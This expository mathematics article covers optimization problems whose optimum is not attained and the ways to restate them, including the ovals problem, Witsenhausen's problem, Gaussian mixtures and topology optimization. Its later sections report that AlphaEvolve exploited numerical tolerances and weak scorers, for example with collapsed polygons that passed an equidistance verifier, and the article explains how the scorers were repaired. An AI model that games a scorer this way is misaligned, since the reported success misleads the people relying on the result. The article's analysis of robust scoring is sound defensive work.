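In *A Dual Variational Principle for the Moser-Trudinger Inequality* (2026), Li and Sun prove that the supremum lies between 4.4027320 and 4.4027321 and that exactly one function and its negative attain it. Part of the proof uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer carries guaranteed error bounds through every step.

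They also give a short derivation of the number 1 + e by converting the problem into one about functions f on the interval from 0 to 1 with ∫f² ≤ 1. The new score is the integral of −log(1 − Z), where Z(x) = (∫₀ˣ f)²/x. Its supremum is the logarithm of the old one. The new score does not drop when a maximizing sequence passes to its limit, so a maximum exists.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Z ≤ 1. Functions f for which Z reaches 1 at some point x₀ represent concentration. Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz forces such an f to be constant up to x₀ and 0 afterwards. Its score is x₀ − x₀ log x₀ − (1 − x₀) log(1 − x₀), which has a maximum of log(1 + e) at x₀ = e/(1 + e).

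The *singular* Moser–Trudinger inequality adds a weight that is infinite at the origin. In the plane, the quantity to maximize is the integral of (exp(αu²) − 1)/|x|^β, where β is at least 0 and below 2, and α is at most 4π(1 − β/2). If β is positive, α is below 4π, so a sequence that concentrates away from the origin contributes nothing in the limit, and only concentration at the origin can prevent the maximum from being attained.

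For radial functions on the unit disc centred at the origin, replacing r by r^(1−β/2) turns the critical singular problem into the ordinary one and multiplies the integral by 1/(1 − β/2). For β = 1 and α = 2π, the integral therefore approaches at most 2πe ≈ 17.08 along concentrating sequences, while its supremum is about 21.38.

*Extremals for the Singular Moser-Trudinger Inequality via n-Harmonic Transplantation* (Csató, Roy and Nguyen, 2018) proves that a maximum exists on every bounded smooth domain in two or more dimensions. The proof carries functions from the ball to the domain along the level sets of a Green's function, which preserves their energy. This multiplies the highest value that concentrating functions can approach by a certain factor and the supremum by at least that factor, so the supremum remains the larger of the two, as it is on the ball. In the plane, a weighted isoperimetric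 inequality was enough to show this. In higher dimensions that inequality fails even for balls not centred at the origin, so the proof needed a new one.

### The ovals problem

Sometimes a degenerate limit and actual shapes give the same value. Take a closed curve of length 2π with curvature κ, and let λ be the smallest value of ∫(f′² + κ²f²) / ∫f² among functions f on the curve. A circle has κ = 1 everywhere, so a constant f gives λ = 1. In *Connection between the Lieb--Thirring conjecture for Schroedinger operators and an isoperimetric problem*, Benguria and Loss linked a bound on the energy levels of a quantum particle to the claim that no such curve has λ below 1, but they proved only that λ is at least 1/2.

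The circle is not the only curve with λ = 1. Multiplying f by the curve's unit tangent gives a vector Ψ that varies along the curve. The quotient becomes ∫|Ψ′|² / ∫|Ψ|², and the curve closes up exactly when the directions of Ψ average to 0. For any α ≥ 1, the vector Ψ = (α cos s, α⁻¹ sin s) traces an ellipse, and both integrals equal π(α² + α⁻²), so the quotient is 1. The direction of Ψ reverses after half a period, so the directions average to 0 and the curve closes.

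| α | Length of the oval | Width | Largest curvature | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (circle) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.65 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 0.11 | 100 | 1 |

As α grows, the ovals flatten to a segment of length π, covered once in each direction, while λ stays at 1. A bound on λ therefore does not bound the curvature, and the usual method of extracting a limit fails.

*Existence and Regularity for a Curvature Dependent Variational Problem* (Denzler, 2013) proved that a best curve exists, without determining its λ. Denzler enlarged the admissible set by allowing Ψ to vanish on part of the curve, where the direction can then be chosen freely to close the loop. In the enlarged problem, a minimising sequence has an admissible limit.

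The circle shows that the minimum is at most 1. On any stretch of length ℓ between zeros of Ψ, the quotient is at least (π/ℓ)², so every such stretch must have length at least π. The whole curve has length 2π, so there are at most two such stretches. The limit must therefore be a genuine curve, a doubled segment, or a curve with one shorter stretch of zeros, which Denzler calls D-shaped. He excluded the D-shaped case by showing that a small local change would lower the quotient.

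An optimal curve exists in both remaining cases. If the minimum of the enlarged problem is below 1, the doubled segment can't attain it, because the segment's value is exactly 1, so a genuine curve does. If the minimum is 1, the circle attains it.

In March 2025, *Solution of the Ovals problem*, by Chitour, Denzler and colleagues, announced a proof that the minimum is 1. *Withdrawal of: Solution of the Ovals problem* retracted it after four other mathematicians pointed out that an operator in one lemma was not self-adjoint, although the argument required it to be. Linde had meanwhile raised the lower bound to 0.81, and to 0.8246 with a numerical evaluation. In September 2026, Suragan's *An Improved Bound for the Ovals Problem* raised it to 0.9618.

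Two months later, Suragan (2026) proved in *A Proof of the Ovals Conjecture* that λ is at least 1 for every closed curve of length 2π, in the plane or in higher dimensions. Equality holds for exactly the ovals in the family above, which include the circle.

The proof starts from Denzler's existence theorem because it analyses an equation that a minimising curve must satisfy. This is an equation of motion for Ψ, with an extra force that comes from the condition that the curve must close. If this force is 0, Ψ moves like a harmonic oscillator and traces an ellipse, so the curve is one of the ovals. If it isn't 0, comparing each half-turn of Ψ with that of a harmonic oscillator shows that the directions can't average to 0, so the curve wouldn't close.

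Suragan also shows that any Ψ whose quotient is close enough to 1 is close to one that belongs to an oval or to the doubled segment. If λ is stationary at a strictly convex curve with positive curvature, that curve is a global minimiser, so a search among such curves can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

Georgiev and colleagues had tested AlphaEvolve on the problem before the proof. The system proposed interpolation points for the two coordinates of the curve and for f, and a program computed the quotient. Most runs reached the circle with a constant f within a few iterations, but no run found the other ovals.

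These runs gave the correct value, 1, but a search can only bound an infimum from above, so they couldn't exclude a curve with λ = 0.99. The optimal curves include arbitrarily flat ovals, but the runs repeatedly converged to the circle, which misleadingly suggested a single optimum far from any collapse.

Starting some runs from flattened curves would have been a useful test. On an oval with α = 10, the score is already 1 and its slope is zero, so a search that starts there would not move back toward the circle. It would return a curve thirty times as long as it is wide, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that no optimum exists.

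## Ways to restate the problem

We can restate a problem that has no optimum in five ways: ask for the supremum instead of an object, admit degenerate objects, add a separation constraint, change the score, or limit the candidates to a finite list. Each version is a different problem and can have a different answer. For polygons with five corners, the answer can be the number 3, a segment covered twice, a thin pentagon shaped like a house, or the regular pentagon.

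### Ask for the supremum

The version closest to the original is to find the supremum, prove that no admissible object exceeds it, and give a sequence of admissible objects that approaches it. For convex pentagons with perimeter 1, the supremum is 3, and the bound follows from five triangle inequalities.

The sequence is best requested as a recipe that takes any tolerance η and returns an admissible object within η of the supremum. For the pentagons, the recipe can use a shape with two corners at the left end, a distance δ apart, and three at the right end. The three right-hand corners form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length δ and the right angle pointing outward, like the gable of a house lying on its side. The pentagon is just long enough to have perimeter 1. These pentagons are strictly convex and score more than 3 − 3.18δ, so δ = η/4 is small enough for any η up to 0.4.

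The proof and the sequence are also useful separately. A proof alone gives an upper bound on the supremum, which may be too high, and a sequence alone gives a lower bound. For an infimum, the proof gives the lower bound and the sequence gives the upper bound. Dumitrescu shows that the squared distances between the corners of any polygon with perimeter 1 add up to at least 1/8, even if its sides cross. For an even number n of corners, a path that alternates between two points 1/n apart has a sum of exactly 1/4. The infimum is therefore between 1/8 and 1/4, and narrowing that range would be progress that others can check.

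A numerical search can supply only the sequence, so someone still has to prove the bound. A common mistake is to report the last value of a search as the supremum. This version yields no single object to build or draw, and it is useless if the score has no finite bound.

### Admit the degenerate objects

Witsenhausen asked in 1970 for the largest sum of squared distances among n points if no two are more than 1 apart. He allowed points to coincide. For six points in the plane the answer is 12, reached by placing two points at each corner of an equilateral triangle of side 1. Of the 15 pairs, three have distance 0 and twelve have distance 1.

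To show that 12 is the maximum, we use an identity: for any six points, the sum of squared distances over all pairs is six times the sum of squared distances from their mean. If the points lie in the plane and no two are more than 1 apart, they fit in a disc of radius 1/√3 by Jung's theorem. Their squared distances from the disc's centre therefore add up to at most 6 × 1/3 = 2. Measuring from the mean instead cannot increase this sum, so the sum over all pairs is at most 6 × 2 = 12.

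Lim and McCann (2019), in *Isodiametry, variance, and regular simplices from particle interactions*, also use Jung's theorem to settle when equality holds. To reach 12, all six points must be on the rim of the disc, their mean must be its centre, and no smaller disc can contain them. Jung's theorem then implies that the points include the corners of an equilateral triangle of side 1. Every other point is on the rim and within distance 1 of all three corners, so it must coincide with one of them. Since the mean is at the centre, each corner has two points.

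The doubled triangle is therefore the only arrangement that scores 12. If we require the points to be distinct, the supremum is still 12, but there is no maximum. We can approach 12 by placing a smaller equilateral triangle of side s inside the first, with the same centre and orientation. The six corners score 6 + 6s², which is 10.86 for s = 0.9 and 11.88 for s = 0.99.

The same happens for every larger number of points. Witsenhausen conjectured that the best arrangement spreads the points as evenly as possible over the corners of the triangle, or of a regular simplex in higher dimensions. Pillichshammer proved this for the plane. Benassi and Malagoli proved it for every dimension, and proved that no other arrangement is optimal, in *The sum of squared distances under a diameter constraint, in arbitrary dimension* (2008). Seven points in the plane, for example, split into groups of three,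 two and two, for a score of 16. In the best arrangement of four or more points in the plane, some points coincide, so requiring distinct points removes the maximum.

Admitting degenerate objects gives an exact answer and shows what every near-optimal arrangement of distinct points looks like. But someone who wanted six locations for weather stations gets only three. We also have to record how many points are at each corner of the doubled triangle to get its score of 12, because as a set it is just three points and its score is 3.

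For tensors, de Silva and Lim propose accepting the limits as *weak solutions*, which means using border rank instead of rank. This requires describing all the limits, which they do explicitly for sums of two terms.

### Add a separation constraint

In the pentagon problem, we can require every two corners to be at least δ apart. If we also allow flat pentagons, the admissible set is compact and a best pentagon exists for every δ up to 0.2. For δ up to 0.125, its score is between 3 − 4δ and 3. The flat pentagons reach 3 − 4δ, and the house-shaped pentagons do better.

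| δ | Flat pentagon | House-shaped pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.727 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 2.851 |
| 0.01 | 2.96 | 2.969 |
| 0.001 | 2.996 | 2.9968 |

At δ = 0.2 the answer is the regular pentagon. The five sides add up to 1 and none can be shorter than 0.2, so each equals 0.2. If the path turns by an angle τ at a corner, the diagonal that cuts off this corner has length 0.4 cos(τ/2). The five turning angles add up to 360°, and because cosine is concave between 0° and 90°, the total length of the diagonals is largest when the angles are equal. This gives the familiar score of 2.618.

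The answer depends on the δ chosen by whoever poses the problem, and can be anywhere from 2.618 to just below 3. It is much better to report the maximum as a function of δ, which is about 3 − 3.17δ for small δ. Unlike the single value 2.969, this formula gives both the supremum and how much the maximum drops when the corners are kept apart.

The purpose of the problem should determine δ. For instance, if the corners mark holes to be drilled in a plate, the drill determines the smallest spacing. The constraint should not depend on the unit of length, so we state δ as a fraction of the perimeter or of the largest distance. δ must also be small enough that some objects satisfy the constraint, which for the pentagons means δ ≤ 0.2.

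If δ has no natural value, we can solve the problem for δ, δ/2 and δ/4 and compare the results. An optimum that lies exactly on the constraint may depend on the choice of δ. In the house-shaped pentagon for δ = 0.01, three of the ten distances are exactly 0.01, and all three shrink when we lower δ. This must happen because no convex pentagon is even a local maximum of the original problem. By contrast, the record arrangement in the 16-point ratio problem is far from the separation constraint, so lowering the bound would change nothing.

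The minimum spacing δ has to shrink as the number of points grows, or the points eventually won't fit. Osting and Simanek (2018), in *A maximal energy pointset configuration problem*, study n points in a fixed region with a score that rises as the points move closer together, so maximizing it without constraints would make them merge. In two dimensions, they require the points to be at least r/√n apart and every place in the region to be within R/√n of a point, where r and R are fixed. If any arrangement meets both conditions, a best one exists.

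The problem can also be restated by replacing the individual sites with a density that has a lower and an upper limit. The best density equals one of the two limits almost everywhere. On an interval of length 1 with average density 1 and limits of 0.5 and 2, it is 2 on the middle third and 0.5 elsewhere. The score determines where the dense part goes, but whoever poses the problem chooses the limits.

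With many points, requiring them to stay apart can greatly lower the score. In Witsenhausen's problem, two thirds of the n² ordered pairs can have distance 1. *Many antipodes implies many neighbors* (Steinerberger, 2025) proves that a planar set with many pairs at nearly the largest distance also has many pairs close together. If all distances between points are more than ε and at most 1, the paper's inequality allows at most about n/ε^(3/4) ordered pairs at distance 1 − ε or more, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. So with many points, no positive δ both keeps the score and gives a well-spread arrangement.

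### A score with no finite bound: the Gaussian mixture

Statisticians use separation constraints when fitting a *Gaussian mixture*, a problem in which the supremum is infinite. A Gaussian mixture describes data as coming from several normal distributions, called components, each with its own mean and standard deviation. Statisticians usually fit it by maximising the *likelihood*, the product of the mixture's densities at the data points. But if one component is centred on a data point and its standard deviation shrinks to 0, the density at that point grows without limit. The other components keep the density positive at the remaining points, so the likelihood tends to infinity.

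For example, a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 has a log-likelihood of −8.83 on the five data points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A mixture can give half the weight to that distribution and half to a narrow component with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

| σ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.58 |
| 0.01 | −7.33 |
| 0.001 | −5.04 |
| 0.000001 | 1.87 |

Each tenfold reduction in σ adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The "best" fit therefore just singles out one data point.

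*A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions* (Hathaway, 1985) requires the ratio of any two components' variances to stay above a fixed positive number. One variance then can't approach 0 unless all of them do. When they all do, and the data have more distinct values than the mixture has components, some data point lies many standard deviations from every mean. The density there falls to 0 much faster than the densities at other points rise, so the likelihood stays bounded and a best fit exists. Changing the unit of measurement doesn't affect the ratio, whereas a condition such as σ ≥ 0.01 would mean something different in metres and in millimetres.

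The value of b still matters. In the example, b = 0.1 keeps σ at 0.141 or more, where the narrow component gives a log-likelihood of −9.90, below that of the single normal distribution. With b = 0.001, σ can fall to 0.0014, and the log-likelihood is −5.38. A maximum exists in both cases, but for the smaller b it is still a spurious fit to individual data points.

Hathaway also proved that the constrained fit converges to the true distribution as the sample grows, provided that the true distribution satisfies the constraint. Tan, Chen and Zhang point out in *Consistency of the constrained maximum likelihood estimator in finite normal mixture models* that the guarantee doesn't apply otherwise, so they let the bound shrink as the sample grows. Tanaka (2018) showed in *Strong consistency of MLE for finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* that the bound can be as small as exp(−nᵈ) for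 a sample of size n and any d between 0 and 1. For n = 100 and d = 1/2, that is about 0.000045.

The rough reason is that a component centered on one data point gains about log(1/b) in log-likelihood, which is nᵈ when the bound is b = exp(−nᵈ). The gain per observation is then nᵈ/n, which tends to 0 if d is below 1. If b shrinks faster than exp(−n), the convergence fails.

The constraint is also very hard to impose within the EM algorithm, the standard iterative method for fitting mixtures, according to *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016). Ingrassia found bounds on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices that guarantee the constraint holds and are compatible with common practice.

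The constraint can also fail when the model changes. *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (2013) adds a component with constant density everywhere to absorb outliers. All the normal components can then shrink together onto a few data points without violating the ratio bound, because the constant component keeps the density positive at the other points. This model therefore needs a further constraint, which depends on the data. Any change to the score or the class of objects requires a new check for ways to degenerate.

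### Change the score

We can also rule out collapse by replacing the sum of squared distances with the product of the distances. The product is 0 whenever two points coincide, so the points in a best arrangement are always distinct. *On the maximum product of distances of diameter 2 point sets* (Cambie, Decadt and colleagues, 2026) studies this product for n points with no two more than 2 apart.

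For five points, only the regular pentagon is optimal. Cambie and colleagues show that the points of an optimal arrangement are the corners of a convex polygon. Each of the five diagonals is at most 2. A known bound on the perimeter limits the average side to 4 sin 18° ≈ 1.236. Numbers with a given sum have the largest product when all are equal, so the product of the five sides is at most (4 sin 18°)⁵. Reaching the bounds on both sides and diagonals requires equal sides and five diagonals of length 2, which gives the regular pentagon.

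For six points, a numerical search by Cambie and colleagues found a hexagon whose corners alternate between distances of 1.155 and 0.845 from the centre. If we scale it so that the largest distance between corners is 1, the smallest is 0.518, so no two corners are close to merging. The sum of squared distances is then only 9.22, while the supremum is 12. The hexagon is a good answer if we want six well-spread points, but it is a worse answer to Witsenhausen's question than the two nested triangles with s = 0.9.

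The new problem can also be harder than the old one. Witsenhausen's problem has a one-line answer for every n, but for even n Cambie and colleagues doubt that a general description of the best product is within reach. For n = 4, the square is not optimal. The six distances in a square with diagonal 2 have product 16, while those in the kite with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (√3, 1) and (√3, −1) have product 17.15.

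We can also keep the score and subtract a penalty that grows as the object degenerates, as AlphaEvolve's users did for short sides. For the flat pentagons with score 3 − 4ε, suppose we subtract λ/ε for a small positive λ. The best spacing is then ε = √λ/2, and the penalised score is 3 − 4√λ. With λ = 0.0001, the spacing is 0.005 and the penalised score is 2.96. With λ = 0.000001, the spacing is 0.0005. The weight λ thus serves the same purpose as δ, but it is harder to interpret. Because the penalised score mixes two quantities, we should always report the original score separately.

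A weak penalty may not prevent collapse. In the Gaussian mixture, the log-likelihood grows like log(1/σ) as a component shrinks onto one data point. Subtracting half of log(1/σ) leaves it unbounded, but subtracting 1/σ for each component keeps it bounded above. *Strong consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for finite mixtures* (2007) warns about such inappropriate penalties and proves that estimates converge to the truth under a suitable penalty on the ratios. *Haussdorff consistency of MLE in folded normal and Gaussian mixtures* (2025) either restricts the parameters to compact sets that exclude collapse or adds a coercive penalty.

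An energy that includes repulsion can still be lowest when points merge. Lim and McCann consider the energy xᵅ/α − xᵝ/β for two particles at distance x, where α is larger than β. A pair's energy is lowest at distance 1, and the particles repel each other at shorter distances. In the plane, if β is at least 2 and α is large enough, the total energy is lowest only when a third of the particles are at each corner of an equilateral triangle of side 1. The repulsive force, xᵝ⁻¹, fades to 0 as two particles meet, so it doesn't push merged particles apart. An energy that is infinite at distance 0, such as 1/x, rules out merging.

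Changing only how we measure spread around a centre does not help either. *Geometrical bounds for the variance and recentered moments* (Lim and McCann, 2020) replaces squared distance from the best centre with any other increasing convex function of distance. In the plane, the three equal clusters are still the only optimum among distributions of mass with no two points more than 1 apart.

### Use a finite class

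If there are finitely many candidates, one of them is best. For the pentagons, we can require corners with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 10 and divide the sum of distances by the perimeter. The grid has 121 points, so there are 198,792,594 ways to choose five of them, few enough for a computer to try them all. This search proves what the optimum is for this grid, and anyone can repeat it.

A finite class also makes checking easier. Squared distances are whole numbers, so a program can check exactly whether two points coincide or three lie on a line. The matrix-multiplication algorithms with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 can also be checked exactly.

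But the degeneration is still present on a grid, only harder to see. The pentagon with corners (0, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1), (9, 2) and (0, 1) is another thin house, and its score is 2.843. On a grid from 0 to 100, the corresponding pentagon, with corners (0, 0), (99, 0), (100, 1), (99, 2) and (0, 1), scores 2.982. As the grid grows, the best score approaches 3, just as it does when δ shrinks. The grid size is therefore part of the problem statement, and results for several sizes are more informative than a single one.

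A grid can also exclude the best shapes known. For example, no equilateral triangle has vertices with whole-number coordinates. The square of its side would be a whole number, so its area, √3/4 times that square, would be irrational, but every triangle on the grid has an area that is a multiple of 1/2. A search on a grid can therefore only approximate Witsenhausen's triangle, and the best approximation may have no visible pattern.

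### Enlarging or restricting the class in structural design

Engineers face the same choice when they look for the stiffest structure they can make from a given amount of material. Replacing one thick bar with several thinner ones can increase the stiffness, and splitting those bars can increase it again. A computer divides the available space into small cells, and the splitting stops only because the cells have a fixed size. Smaller cells give a different design, with more and thinner bars. Around 1980, Cheng and Olhoff saw this in plates of variable thickness, whose computed optima developed more ribs each time they refined the mesh.

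In a simpler problem with the same effect, a path over a horizontal distance of 1 must slope up or down at 45° everywhere, and the goal is to minimize its average squared height. The best path with M straight pieces is a regular zigzag, whose average squared height is 1/(12M²). That is 0.083 for one piece, 0.00083 for ten and 0.0000083 for a hundred. No path attains the infimum of 0, because it would have to be level, which the 45° slope rules out.

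One way to restate the problem is to enlarge the class of allowed solutions. For the path, we can allow an infinitely fine mixture of rising and falling pieces at every point. The optimum is then a level path that is half rising and half falling everywhere, with score 0. Structural engineers do this by *homogenisation*. They calculate how an infinitely fine mixture of material and holes behaves, then allow it as a material. Bendsøe and Kikuchi turned this into a practical design method in 1988. The optimum may be impossible to manufacture, but no ordinary structure can do better, and it shows where fine detail would improve a design.

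The alternative is to restrict the class. A *perimeter limit* caps the total length of the boundary between material and empty space, so the design can't have endlessly many holes. A *minimum length scale* rules out bars thinner than a given width. For the path, either a limit of nine folds or a minimum length of 0.1 for each straight piece leads to the zigzag with ten pieces. The optimum lies on the limit in both cases, so the limit should be based on the manufacturing process, not the size of the cells.

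The enlarged problem gives a bound, and the restricted problem gives a structure that someone can build. A finer design could improve on that structure by at most the difference between the two scores. For the path, using more than ten pieces could gain at most 0.00083.

### Choosing a version

We can also ask for both the supremum of the pentagon problem and the best pentagon for δ = 0.01. If we can ask only one question, the choice depends on what we want to learn.

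| What the asker wants to learn | Version to pose | What to specify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible bound | Supremum, proof and approaching sequence | That the answer is a number, not an object | A search result passes for a proven bound |
| What near-optimal objects look like | Admit degenerate objects | Whether points may coincide, and how to count them | The optimum is of no practical use |
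| The best object for a real use | Separation constraint | δ, relative to the size of the object | δ determines the answer |
| How much separation costs | Separation constraint with several values of δ | The range of δ | The values are too large to show the trend |
| A well-spread object, whatever its original score | New score that punishes merging | The exact score, and the weight of any penalty | The penalty is too weak, or the new problem is harder |
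| An optimum that a computer can prove by trying every case | Finite class | The size of the grid or the allowed coefficients | The optimum changes with the grid |
| A sensible fit when the score has no finite bound | Ratio bound or strong penalty | The bound, and how it changes with the sample size | A loose bound still allows spurious fits |

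## Scoring rules and checkers that near-collapse cannot satisfy

A search is constrained only by the conditions its scorer enforces, so a numerical tolerance can allow near-collapsed solutions even when the problem has been carefully restated to exclude them. This happened with a question of Paul Erdős about convex polygons.

### Four vertices at the same distance

Does every convex polygon have a vertex with no four other vertices equidistant from it? A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at one common distance, which may differ from vertex to vertex. Erdős originally conjectured in 1946 that every convex polygon has a vertex with no three other vertices equidistant from it. Danzer refuted this with a nine-vertex polygon, according to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 97*, which states the question formally and summarises its history.

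In Danzer's polygon, the common distance depends on the vertex. Fishburn and Reeds showed in *Unit Distances Between Vertices of a Convex Polygon* (1992) that it can be the same for all vertices. In their construction, the vertices form two groups on opposite sides of a line, and each vertex is at distance 1 from three vertices in the other group. The smallest polygon of this type has 20 vertices.

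Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every vertex is the same distance from four others. Terence Tao, one of the group, reports in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that their first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points so close together that the verifier could not distinguish the distances.

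An octagon is enough to pass such a test. Its corners lie on a circle of diameter 1, four clustered at one end of a diameter and four at the other. Let 2δ be the angle between neighbouring corners of a cluster, as seen from the centre. A corner at the end of its cluster is then at distances 1, cos δ, cos 2δ and cos 3δ from the four corners of the opposite cluster. If the two end corners of a cluster are ε apart, these four distances differ by at most about ε²/2, because shifting a point sideways by ε changes its distance from a point 1 away only from 1 to √(1 + ε²).

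For ε = 0.01 the distances differ by 0.00005, which a careful scorer would detect. For ε = 10⁻⁶ they differ by 5 × 10⁻¹³, so a scorer with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² accepts the octagon. For ε = 10⁻⁸ the difference is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and double-precision arithmetic rounds all four distances to exactly 1, so even a scorer with no tolerance treats them as equal. At that size the four corners of a cluster also round to points on a straight line. The stored polygon is then not strictly convex, but it still passes a convexity test that allows angles of 180°.

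The same problem arises with any number in place of four. A convex polygon with its vertices in two tight clusters of 100 would pass as one in which every vertex has 100 others equidistant from it. Erdős also conjectured that there is some k for which every convex polygon has a vertex with no k others equidistant from it. A scorer with a tolerance would accept a false counterexample for every k.

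The largest difference among the four distances therefore has infimum 0 over convex octagons, whether or not a counterexample exists. Erdős asked whether any convex polygon attains 0, and a search that finds ever smaller errors does not help answer this.

### Dividing by the square of the shortest side

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by accounting for side lengths. They scaled the polygon so that the largest distance between vertices was 1. For each vertex, the scorer sorted the distances to all the others and chose the four consecutive distances with the smallest total gap. If these are d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄, with mean d, the error is the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d. The scorer then divided this error by s², where s is the length of the shortest side.

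The printed error is 1 when the four distances are equal, so a perfect vertex would score 1/s² instead of 0. A counterexample with s = 0.2 would score 25, worse than the regular octagon, which scores 7.9 although none of its vertices has four others at the same distance. The printed score of a polygon is also the minimum over its vertices, which picks out the worst vertex only if the errors are negated, as they would be in a system that maximises. The calculations below therefore subtract 1 from the printed error at each vertex and use the largest result, e, as the polygon's score. Lower values of e are better.

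| Octagon | Shortest side s | e | e/s | e/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.383 | 0.153 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Two clusters | 0.1 | 0.0286 | 0.29 | 2.86 |
| Two clusters | 0.01 | 0.000275 | 0.0275 | 2.75 |
| Two clusters | 10⁻⁶ | 2.75 × 10⁻¹² | 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.75 |

The collapsing octagons beat the regular one when scored by e or e/s, and their scores approach a perfect 0. Dividing e by s² instead cancels the gain, and their score approaches 2.75.

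No other way of arranging two small clusters of four does much better. Let A and A′ be the end corners of one cluster, and B and B′ those of the other. Unless both clusters are nearly perpendicular to the line between them, some of the distances differ by far more than s². If they are perpendicular, a sideways offset h between two opposite corners adds about h²/2 to their distance. Expanding the squares gives

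(AB − AB′) − (A′B − A′B′) ≈ ±(AA′)(BB′).

Each cluster has four corners at least s apart, so AA′ and BB′ are at least about 3s and the right-hand side is at least about 9s² in size. One of the two brackets is then at least 4.5s². The distances from A or from A′ therefore spread over at least 4.5s², and some distance differs from their mean by at least half of that. So e/s² can't fall below about 2.25 as the clusters shrink, which is more than twice the score of the regular octagon.

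The square is thus the smallest power that works, because with any smaller power the score still falls to 0 as the octagon collapses. A larger power would also exclude collapse, but it would give more weight to long sides and less to equal distances. Fixing the largest distance is also necessary, because enlarging a polygon tenfold leaves e unchanged and divides e/s² by 100.

This calculation covers octagons with two clusters, but polygons with more corners can degenerate in other ways. With three clusters of four at the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle, each vertex needs equal distances to only one of the other two clusters. If the cluster at B is perpendicular to AB, the one at C to BC and the one at A to CA, the distances from A to B, from B to C and from C to A again differ by amounts that shrink in proportion to s². So e/s² stays finite here too, and we need a separate calculation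 to determine whether such a polygon can beat the regular octagon. A scorer for another problem may need a different power, which we can find by working out how fast the error shrinks with the margin.

The repaired score must also be computed with enough digits. In the octagon with ε = 10⁻⁸, all four distances round to 1, so the program computes both e and e/s² as 0 and reports a perfect counterexample. A rounding error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in e becomes an error of 2 in the score when s = 10⁻⁸, but only 2 × 10⁻⁶ when s = 10⁻⁵. The scorer should reject sides shorter than 10⁻⁵ or switch to higher precision for them.

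With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others equidistant from it, but none with four. The first result is a useful control, since such polygons exist and the search could reach them with this score. The failure to find a polygon with four is only weak evidence that none exists. A polygon with n vertices has 2n coordinates, four of which only fix its position, orientation and scale. Requiring four equidistant vertices at every corner imposes 3n equations on the remaining 2n − 4 numbers, so a solution needs symmetry or something else that makes many of the equations redundant. Requiring three imposes 2n equations, which is also more than the number of unknowns, yet Danzer's polygon satisfies them.

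### Touching cylinders

Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai proved, after months of computation, that seven infinite cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues used the problem as a test and also tried eight cylinders. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the scorer defined the loss as the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs of axes. A loss of 0 would mean that every pair touches.

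The distance between two lines jumps when they become parallel. Take a vertical line through the origin and a second line through the point (√21, 2, 0). If the second line is also vertical, the distance between them is √(21 + 4) = 5. If we tilt the second line by any angle θ toward the plane x = 0, keeping y = 2, the distance is exactly 2. The closest points are at height √21/tan θ, which is about 4,583 for θ = 0.001 radians.

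These two cylinders do touch, far above the starting point. But the formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle θ between them, which magnifies rounding errors when θ is small. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 10⁻⁸ when θ = 10⁻⁸ and to about 0.1 when θ = 10⁻¹⁵. When the axes are nearly parallel, a search can look for rounding errors that make every computed distance equal 2.

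To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to lie in the cube [0, 100]³. This rules out the contact at height 4,583 and stops the axes from all becoming parallel. If the contacts stayed in the cube while every angle shrank to 0, the limit would consist of parallel lines, each exactly 2 away from every other. At most three lines can be arranged that way, since no four points in a plane are all the same distance apart.

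For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reached a loss of about 10⁻²³ within two hours, so no distance was off by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹². For eight, the loss never fell below 0.003. With 28 pairs of axes, that means at least one distance was off by 0.01 or more.

The two results agree with a count of unknowns and equations. After we fix the position and orientation of the whole arrangement, n cylinders have 4n − 6 free parameters, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must touch gives one equation. Seven cylinders have 22 parameters and 21 equations, while eight have 26 parameters and 28 equations. As with the equidistant vertices, the count makes a solution for eight unlikely but does not rule it out.

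### The moving sofa

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest area of a flat shape that can pass through an L-shaped corridor of width 1. Gerver found a shape with area 2.2195, and Baek proved that no larger one exists. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiment, AlphaEvolve generated a path, written as a list of positions. A program then took a shape filling the whole corridor and removed every point that left the corridor along the path.

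If the program tests only the listed positions, AlphaEvolve can list just two, one in each arm of the corridor. A rectangle of width 1 and length 10 fits in the corridor at both positions, so the program reports an area of 10, although the rectangle can't move between the arms without passing through the wall. A longer list doesn't remove the error, since the shape can still cut through the inner corner between consecutive positions.

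Tao says that the final scorer counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove were inside the corridor at all times. One way to do this is to limit how far the shape moves between listed positions. If no point travels more than 0.01 from one position to the next, every point is always within 0.005 of where it was at one of them. A point that is at least 0.005 from the walls at every listed position therefore never leaves the corridor. This method leaves out a narrow strip of the true shape, but it can't count area that doesn't fit.

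For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, Georgiev and colleagues divided the sofa into small cells, moved it in very small steps and counted only the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved that the sofa found by AlphaEvolve has a volume of at least 1.81, about 0.03 below their best estimate of 1.84. Even this lower bound is larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.739 and 1.770. With similarly cautious scoring in the plane, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of Gerver's area.

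### What exact and interval arithmetic can prove

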